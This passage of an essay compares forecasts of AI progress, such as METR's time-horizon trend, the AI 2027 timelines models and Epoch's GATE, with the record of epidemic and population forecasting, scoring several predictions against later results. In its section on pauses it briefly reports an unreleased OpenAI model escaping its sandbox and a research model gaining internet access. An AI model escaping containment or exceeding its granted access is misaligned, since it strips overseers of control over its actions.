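Suppose a is 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 90%, which puts the newer model 2.2 points ahead. On a harder benchmark, the newer model scores 10% and the newest scores 50%, which puts the newest another 2.2 points ahead. The newest model is therefore 4.4 points ahead of the oldest, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch then rescales the points to make them easier to read.

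Like METR's measure, the index does not explain why AI improves. A forecaster extends it as a straight line over time, whereas METR's horizon grows exponentially, yet the two describe much the same progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps, so one more point or doubling need not always mean the same gain in ability. On this view, exponential growth in task length does not necessarily mean that capability grows exponentially.

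Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that capability growth sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train AI models by rewarding correct answers. The analysis found no speed-up on a fourth measure, but there was too little early data to rule one out.

### The AI Futures Project's timelines models

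In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates first programming and then AI research during 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's time horizon to forecast when AI could replace human programmers. The model allowed for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, gave this possibility a 45% chance.

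Shrinking doubling times have a large effect. If the first doubling takes 150 days and each later one takes 10% less time, progress compares with steady doubling as follows:

| Number of doublings | Days with steady doubling | Days if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 285 |
| 5 | 750 | 614 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 977 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 1,318 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 1,500 |

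On the second curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,500 days, whether it starts at one minute or one day. Von Foerster's doomsday equation for population belongs to the same mathematical family. The two curves are hard to tell apart in early data because they are only 15 days apart after two doublings.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of the critique concerns this curve, for which titotal found no good justification in theory or data. *The practical value of flawed models* agrees that the curve is unjustified but defends using imperfect models to prepare for the future. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and, according to titotal, accepted some of the points and promised changes.

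Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. He acknowledged that ruling it out would make superhuman AI programmers by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, though his updated model still gave them more than a 10% chance. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued that the alternative to modelling is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is a fair defence of building a model, but when an arbitrary curve affects the date this much, the model mostly shows what follows from its designers' judgement and does little to test it.

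The group's newer AI Futures Model has a clearer mechanism, based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More computing power and more research increase effective compute, which makes AI more capable. Better AI then speeds up research, which increases effective compute further. The model still requires an estimate of how much effective compute would automate programming. At first, the forecasters made this estimate by extending METR's trend to a time horizon they considered sufficient.

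Two of these inputs changed in early 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut the required 80% horizon from three work-years to one because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour, a work-year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, these changes reduce the time needed to reach the required horizon from 69 months to 44. Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

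In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the use of METR's horizon a "huge" weakness, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough or whether its growth will speed up. They added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times as fast programmers work with AI. For uplift, they extrapolated the amount above 1. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will be five times as fast after eighteen months. Uplift is closer to the process the model simulates, but the forecast still depends on extending an exponential.

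### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI could affect the whole economy. It combines a model of AI development based on computing power, an account of how AI automates work, and an economic growth model in which people choose how much to invest. Investment pays for more computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the increase pays for further investment.

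The growth model is semi-endogenous, which means that technology comes from research but each advance can make the next one harder. A standard equation for this is

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L the amount of research labour and c a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help, and φ is below 1. In the long run technology grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of L. With λ = 1 and φ = −1, for example, research labour growing by 2% a year gives technology growth of about 1%. If AI could do the research and the supply of AI labour grew by 40% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 20% a year.

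GATE's mechanism explains how growth might become explosive, but the result depends on how much computing power AI needs to replace workers, which nobody has measured. Users can change such settings, so GATE's results are scenario projections. No forecast of explosive economic growth driven by AI has resolved so far.

The four approaches rely on mechanism, data and judgement to different degrees:

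| Forecast | Simulated process | Fitted to data | Judged or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | None | Each model's horizon, and the growth rate | Which tasks and base period to use, and the length of most long tasks |
| Epoch's index | None | Capability of AI models and difficulty of benchmarks | Which benchmarks to include |
| AI Futures Model | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Past horizons, coding uplift and revenue | The current growth rate, and what level would automate programming |
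| GATE | Investment, automation and growth increase one another | Some of the default settings | The remaining settings, including any that users change |

### METR's trend against later models

METR's trend is the easiest of these to score because METR kept testing new AI models. The table starts from o3, the last model in Kwa and colleagues' fit, which had a two-hour horizon on the January 2026 tasks. It then extends that horizon using two doubling times, their long-run 207 days and the 143 days they found for 2024 models.

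| AI model | Released | 207-day trend (hours) | 143-day trend (hours) | Measured (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5.4 | 8.4 | About 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 | 23 | About 40 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) and includes the March correction. Both trends were far more accurate than a baseline of no further progress, which would have left the horizon at two hours. But the long-run trend was too low every time, by a factor of more than three by September 2026. The faster trend did well in 2025 but after that was also too low. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven leading models.

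The last row is the least certain. METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos because the suite had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR resumed in November with longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take people about a work-week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

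These results also provide an early check on the extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.5. For September 2026, it gives 49 hours if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 24 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 14 hours if it doubles every 196.5 days. The reported work-week, 40 hours, is closest to the 49-hour forecast. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would reach a work-month in about April 2027.

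These figures do not clearly show the doubling time shrinking. The November estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days in METR's January table, although the tasks have changed. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate does not show that slowdown either, because a tenfold increase each year is also a doubling about every 110 days.

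Several forecasters also expected slower growth than occurred. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon somewhat below 20 hours at the end of 2026. Her own forecasts for the year already seemed much too conservative about a month after she made them.

### Scoring AI 2027

AI 2027 made a bolder prediction about the time horizon, using a curve with shrinking doubling times. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the curve gave an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of the year. The newly released GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model could increase this eightfold in time. None did, and METR's February 2026 figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was still about one hour. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so AI reached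 the predicted level a few months late. When the horizon doubles this fast, a forecast can be far off about its length on a given date but fairly close about when it will reach that length.

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace it had predicted. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025. According to another comment in tdo's thread, the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August. The score had therefore risen 11 points instead of the predicted 21, which is about half the predicted pace.

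*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that AI progress, averaged across categories, was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but the authors considered those figures less reliable. They were grading their own predictions, but they published their calculations.

Part of the shortfall came from a wrong starting value. The group said in a comment that it had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, because a METR study showing that AI could slow them down had not yet come out. That help may have grown during the year even though it ended the year lower than predicted. An epidemic forecaster who starts a simulation with too many infectious people faces the same problem.

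The AI Futures Project calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid automation of AI research would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Measurements of the pace of AI research can test the feedback at the centre of the AI Futures Model. In August 2026 METR began a study inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration.

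METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Employees said that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration.

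The increase in the index is therefore measured, but the share attributed to AI is a judgement. If METR's figures are right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027, even though they had graded most of its 2025 predictions as behind schedule.

They changed their forecasts accordingly. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters in the group expected this to happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting to the report. A shift of this size after one study shows how little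 earlier data had constrained the forecast.

Forecasts based mainly on judgement have been both too high and too low. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's tasks at the time. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

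The Forecasting Research Institute has tested larger groups. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it asked whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave this an average chance of 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, though four related questions are a small sample.

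### From benchmarks to real work

A forecast can be right about a benchmark but wrong about how useful AI will be. Naam compares METR's time horizon with records of work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty instructions and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The METR time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long.

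Part of this gap probably arises because the figures measure different people's time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher there 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to a factor of between two and seven.

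Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. A constant gap would delay the real-world trend without changing its growth rate, but if the difference in growth rates persists, forecasts based on METR's trend will increasingly overestimate what AI can do for these companies. However, five months is a short period, and the kinds of work that employees give to AI may also have changed.

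METR's November tests also showed a gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks requiring judgement. AI models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kwa and colleagues had found in 2025 that AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones but was improving at a similar rate on both. Researchers would have to repeat the November tests on later models to learn whether AI is also improving at a similar rate on tasks requiring judgement.

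## How far the epidemic and population record applies to AI

People arguing about AI trends often bring up the early weeks of COVID-19. In a September 2025 post, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, likened talk of an AI slowdown to early 2020, when commentators played down a pandemic whose scale was already "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends" (PPC Land, *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) that AI was in the "'this seems overblown' phase of something much, much bigger than Covid".

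Sceptics often say that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", which are S-shaped curves such as the logistic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* quotes this slogan and argues against it.

Schrittwieser and Shumer are right that a small number today can become a large one quickly, but extrapolating the early growth of COVID-19 worked for weeks and failed within months. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, which credits the comparison with AI to the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes news reports that it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. If cases double every five days, as the Imperial College team assumed for Britain, 300 cases become about 19,000 in a month and about five billion in four months, by early June 2020. Only about seven million cases had been confirmed by then, and unreported infections cannot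 explain a gap that large.

COVID-19 is also a selective example. Ebola cases were growing exponentially in Liberia in August 2014, and the CDC's projection of what would happen if that growth continued was 28 times too high. Almost everyone was susceptible to both diseases, so the early curves looked equally alarming. But people with Ebola mostly infect others once they are visibly ill, so isolation and safe burials can stop the spread, while people with COVID-19 often pass it on before they have symptoms. Doctors had to study patients to learn this, because case counts don't show at what stage of the illness people infect others.

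The S-curve reply is also true, but it gives no date for when growth will level off. swyx, in *Constance Crozier*, recalls a chart from the pandemic that showed how hard it is to estimate an S-curve while living through it. Commenters on *All exponentials are eventually s curves* point out that forecasters can expect growth to level off too early or too late, and suggest that they state the midpoint and maximum they expect, with error bars. Pearl and Reed gave a midpoint of 1914 and a maximum of 197 million people for the United States, so later censuses could show that their forecast was wrong.

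An Astral Codex Ten essay lists forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early, including UN projections of falling birth rates and an early 2026 paper in which a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons. The birth-rate example is one-sided, since Ciganda and colleagues found that the UN's model predicted too fast a decline in high-fertility countries. The essay also says that epidemics slow down when most people have been infected, but the first waves of COVID-19 ended long before that because people reduced their contacts. A Latent Space reader objected to a similar account, saying that case numbers levelled off because people heeded the warnings.

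For anyone who has no model of AI progress, Astral Codex Ten proposes a default called Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is

T / (T + x)

If the AI trend is dated from 2019, it is seven years old, and the formula gives it an even chance of lasting at least another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. These odds depend on the start date chosen. The faster trend in METR's time horizons began around 2024, so the same formula gives it an even chance of lasting at least about three more years.

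Von Foerster's population curve counts against this rule. His estimates covered about two thousand years of accelerating growth, so in 1960 the rule would have given a 0.25% chance that the acceleration would end within five years, which is about when it ended. Counting from 1800 raises the chance only to 3%. Astral Codex Ten recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", and demographers in 1960 were not ignorant, because they knew roughly how high birth rates can go. How useful the epidemic and population record is for forecasting AI therefore depends on how much forecasters know about AI.

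### Chips, power and accounting rules

A population model starts from the certainty that in ten years everyone who is 30 today will either be 40 or have died. Epidemic models start from the slightly weaker rule that people who have been infected are no longer susceptible, at least until their immunity fades or the virus changes.

The closest parallel in AI to a population is the supply of chips and electricity. Next year's stock of chips equals this year's, plus new chips, minus those that companies retire, and the chips need electricity to run. Data centres and power stations take years to build, so a forecaster can estimate computing power a year or two ahead fairly well, much as a demographer can count the people who will soon turn 30.

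But this rule applies to an input, whereas the population rule applies to the quantity demographers want to forecast. Astral Codex Ten similarly points out that forecasters understand how data centres work and what they cost, but not why scaling laws hold or whether they will continue. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. These forecasters are in much the same position as a demographer who knows the number of women but has little idea of the birth rate.

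Suppose that doubling the task time horizon always requires doubling effective compute. If the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, effective compute must too. If chip supply allows computing power to grow fourfold, better algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 2.5. A forecaster can check the fourfold growth against factory and power plans, but nothing comparable limits the algorithms. The check is still useful because it shows how much algorithmic progress a forecast assumes. Counting births and deaths would similarly have exposed the assumptions behind the doomsday equation.

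A shortage of chips may also slow AI progress less than expected. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that loses half its chips falls behind by less than a third of a step.

### Measuring parameters separately

Epidemiologists can estimate how long people are infectious without using the epidemic curve, by testing patients repeatedly or tracing their contacts. They can then combine this estimate with the growth rate to get a reproduction number. But they still have to infer the infection rate mainly from case counts, so even a good epidemic model is only partly independent of the series it forecasts.

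The equivalent parameters in AI describe the returns to research effort. In the growth equation given earlier for GATE, λ determines how much extra researchers help, and φ determines how hard each new advance is. A long period of steady growth is enough to estimate only the ratio λ/(1 − φ). The two pairs of values below therefore fit the same past but give different forecasts if AI suddenly multiplies research labour by ten.

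| | λ = 1, φ = −1 | λ = 0.5, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth when research labour grows 40% a year | About 20% a year | About 20% a year |
| Immediate speed-up from ten times the research labour | 10 times | About 3 times |

Early epidemic data have the same weakness, but an epidemiologist can resolve the ambiguity by studying patients. An AI forecaster would need a separate measure of progress and would have to see research effort change while everything else stayed the same. METR's study inside Anthropic came close, but METR had to guess how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

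Trials that time programmers with and without AI, such as the METR study that contradicted AI 2027's starting estimate, measure part of the process separately. But their results soon go out of date, because the help that programmers get from AI can change with every new model. The infectious period of COVID-19, by comparison, changed only when a new variant spread.

### How long is the long run?

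Non-mechanistic forecasts of COVID-19 deaths did better than ordinary compartmental ones for the first three weeks ahead, and worse from the fifth week on. People typically passed on the virus about five days after catching it, so four to five weeks is roughly six or seven generations of infection.

The population tests covered five to twenty years, less than one human generation. Nobody has tested a population model over six or seven generations, which would take 170 to 200 years. So the two records don't conflict when mechanism helps with COVID-19 after a month but adds little to forecasts of a state's total population after twenty years. They also don't share a crossover point, after which mechanism starts to help, that a forecaster could convert into AI's terms, because the cohort-component method already helps to forecast age groups over much less than one generation.

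AI has no obvious generation either, so the table uses three possible units. The first is the gap between two Anthropic releases, on 22 September and 9 November 2026. The other two are doublings of METR's task time horizon.

| Unit | Length | Six or seven units |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two releases | 48 days | 9 to 11 months |
| One doubling, at the rate METR estimated in November 2026 | About 110 days | About two years |
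| One doubling, at the rate from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 to 4 years |

The range, from under a year to four years, is too wide to be useful. A better question is when the conditions behind the trend might change. During COVID-19, immunity and behaviour could change within weeks. In a population, people not yet born when the forecast was made begin to have children after about twenty years. For AI, growth in spending on chips or the amount of research that AI does could change within a year or two. Extending a trend without accounting for such changes is probably safer for the next few months than for 2029.

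### Pauses and behavioural feedback

Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, rejects the comparison between AI and COVID-19 because the virus was "indifferent to human institutions", while markets, regulation and slow-moving organizations shape AI. He is right about AI, especially its use in the economy, but wrong about COVID-19. Deaths led people and governments to reduce contacts, and the model that Rahmandad and colleagues built was much less accurate when it left out this response.

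In 2026 AI companies began to respond to AI progress as well. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a restricted computing environment.

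On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He was therefore responding to the trend itself, as people did to rising COVID-19 deaths. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October.

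These interruptions were short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with stronger security (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026; The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By the last week of November, it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Zvi, *AI #196*).

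Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which means making it behave as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

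Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that the company continued to release products. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Some delay therefore seems likely, but the company is the only source for its length.

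Even if all AI progress had stopped during these pauses, the effect would be hard to detect in METR's measurements. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, an 11-day stop leaves it about 7% lower than it would have been, and a six-week stop about 23% lower. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval spanned a factor of more than four. Research continued during the pauses, so the real effect was probably even smaller.

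METR's November estimate shows no slowdown, but GPT-6 Astra, one of the models it is based on, was released before the September pause. Any effect of the autumn pauses would appear only in later models, just as a lockdown affects deaths only after several weeks.

Other measures might matter more than a single delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If each doubling of the time horizon required one new model, and the wait added its full length, the doubling time would rise from 110 days to between 170 and 200, close to the pace from 2019 to 2025. This is an upper limit on the slowdown, because companies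 would do other useful work during the wait.

Competition makes the response to AI different from the response to an epidemic. Staying at home during an outbreak makes a person safer even if nobody else stays at home, but a company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its lead. The employees' statement describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Progress also attracts investment and gives researchers better tools, so the response to AI can speed it up as well as slow it down.

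However, an American slowdown might also slow competitors by giving them less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods.

Forecasters are part of this feedback. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The group's November forecast assumed that nobody would deliberately slow progress, so it was a scenario projection, like CDC's figures for Ebola. If governments impose a pause and progress comes later than forecast, the delay will not show that the forecast was wrong. A forecast of rapid progress could also help cause that progress by encouraging companies and investors to spend more.

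### Test limits and case counts

Reported COVID-19 cases depended on testing as well as infection. Suppose 100,000 people catch the virus in each of two weeks, and clinics detect 10% of them in the first week and 20% in the second. Reported cases double, although the number of new infections has not changed. The opposite error occurs when laboratories reach capacity and reported cases level off while infections continue to rise.

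AI tests can produce the same false plateau, because a model that solves nearly every task scores close to the maximum however capable it is. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If an S-curve were fitted to scores near such a limit, its plateau would reflect the difficulty of the test. METR's longer tasks removed that problem for a while, but changing the tasks can also alter the trend, as it did in January 2026.

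Epidemiologists could check their counts better than AI forecasters can check their measurements. Whether someone has been infected is a matter of fact, so an antibody survey can estimate how many infections the clinics missed. Deaths and hospital admissions provided further series. A task time horizon has no true value independent of the choice of tasks, and AI forecasters have not agreed on a second measure to check it against.

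OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. (Perplexity as usually defined cannot be below 1, so these figures must be on another scale.) Pachocki argues that the measure has stayed meaningful while task benchmarks have gone out of date. But he concedes that it does not directly track performance on the tasks people care about, and that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

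A reliable measure can also mislead if forecasters extend it to things it does not cover. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay on Gary Marcus's blog, praises much of METR's technical work but objects to people using METR's graph to predict that, within a year, AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest hour-long cognitive tasks. Similarly, a correct forecast of COVID-19 cases was little help to hospitals in working out how many beds they would need without an estimate of how severe the cases would be.

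### Is AI too different?

A critic could reject both precedents outright. Demographers can compare thousands of counties, and epidemiologists can study many outbreaks from start to finish. The UN could estimate how a fertility decline ends from countries where it had already ended. AI has a single frontier, where the leading companies learn from one another, and no completed case to study. AI researchers are also trying to get around whatever limits them, which a virus does only by chance mutation. On this view, the record of forecast errors applies only to infection and childbearing, and older technologies would be a better guide to AI.

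Much of this is right, because a 5% error for one county or a reversal in the fifth week depends on how people move, have children and infect one another, and neither figure applies to AI. But older technologies are not a clear guide to AI either. In Astral Codex Ten's own examples, the airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 km/h, while solar power kept growing after official forecasters had repeatedly expected it to level off. A forecaster can't tell which of the two AI resembles without knowing what limits AI, and people disagree about those limits.

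Some lessons also apply whatever is being forecast. Two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten look almost the same early on, whether they count people, infections or hours of work. A range based only on how tightly the data determine a curve leaves out the chance that the curve has the wrong shape. Von Foerster's margin of error and IHME's first ranges had this flaw, and Kwa and colleagues warned that their own range for AI left out most of the uncertainty.

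Other errors come from forecasters' habit of carrying recent rates forward. Whelpton's projections did this with low fertility, the CDC's did it with the spread of Ebola in August 2014, and the AI Futures Project's timelines do it with a recent doubling time. The first two failed when the rates changed. Their failures don't make a change in AI's growth rate more likely, but they are good reasons to test how such a change would affect an AI forecast.
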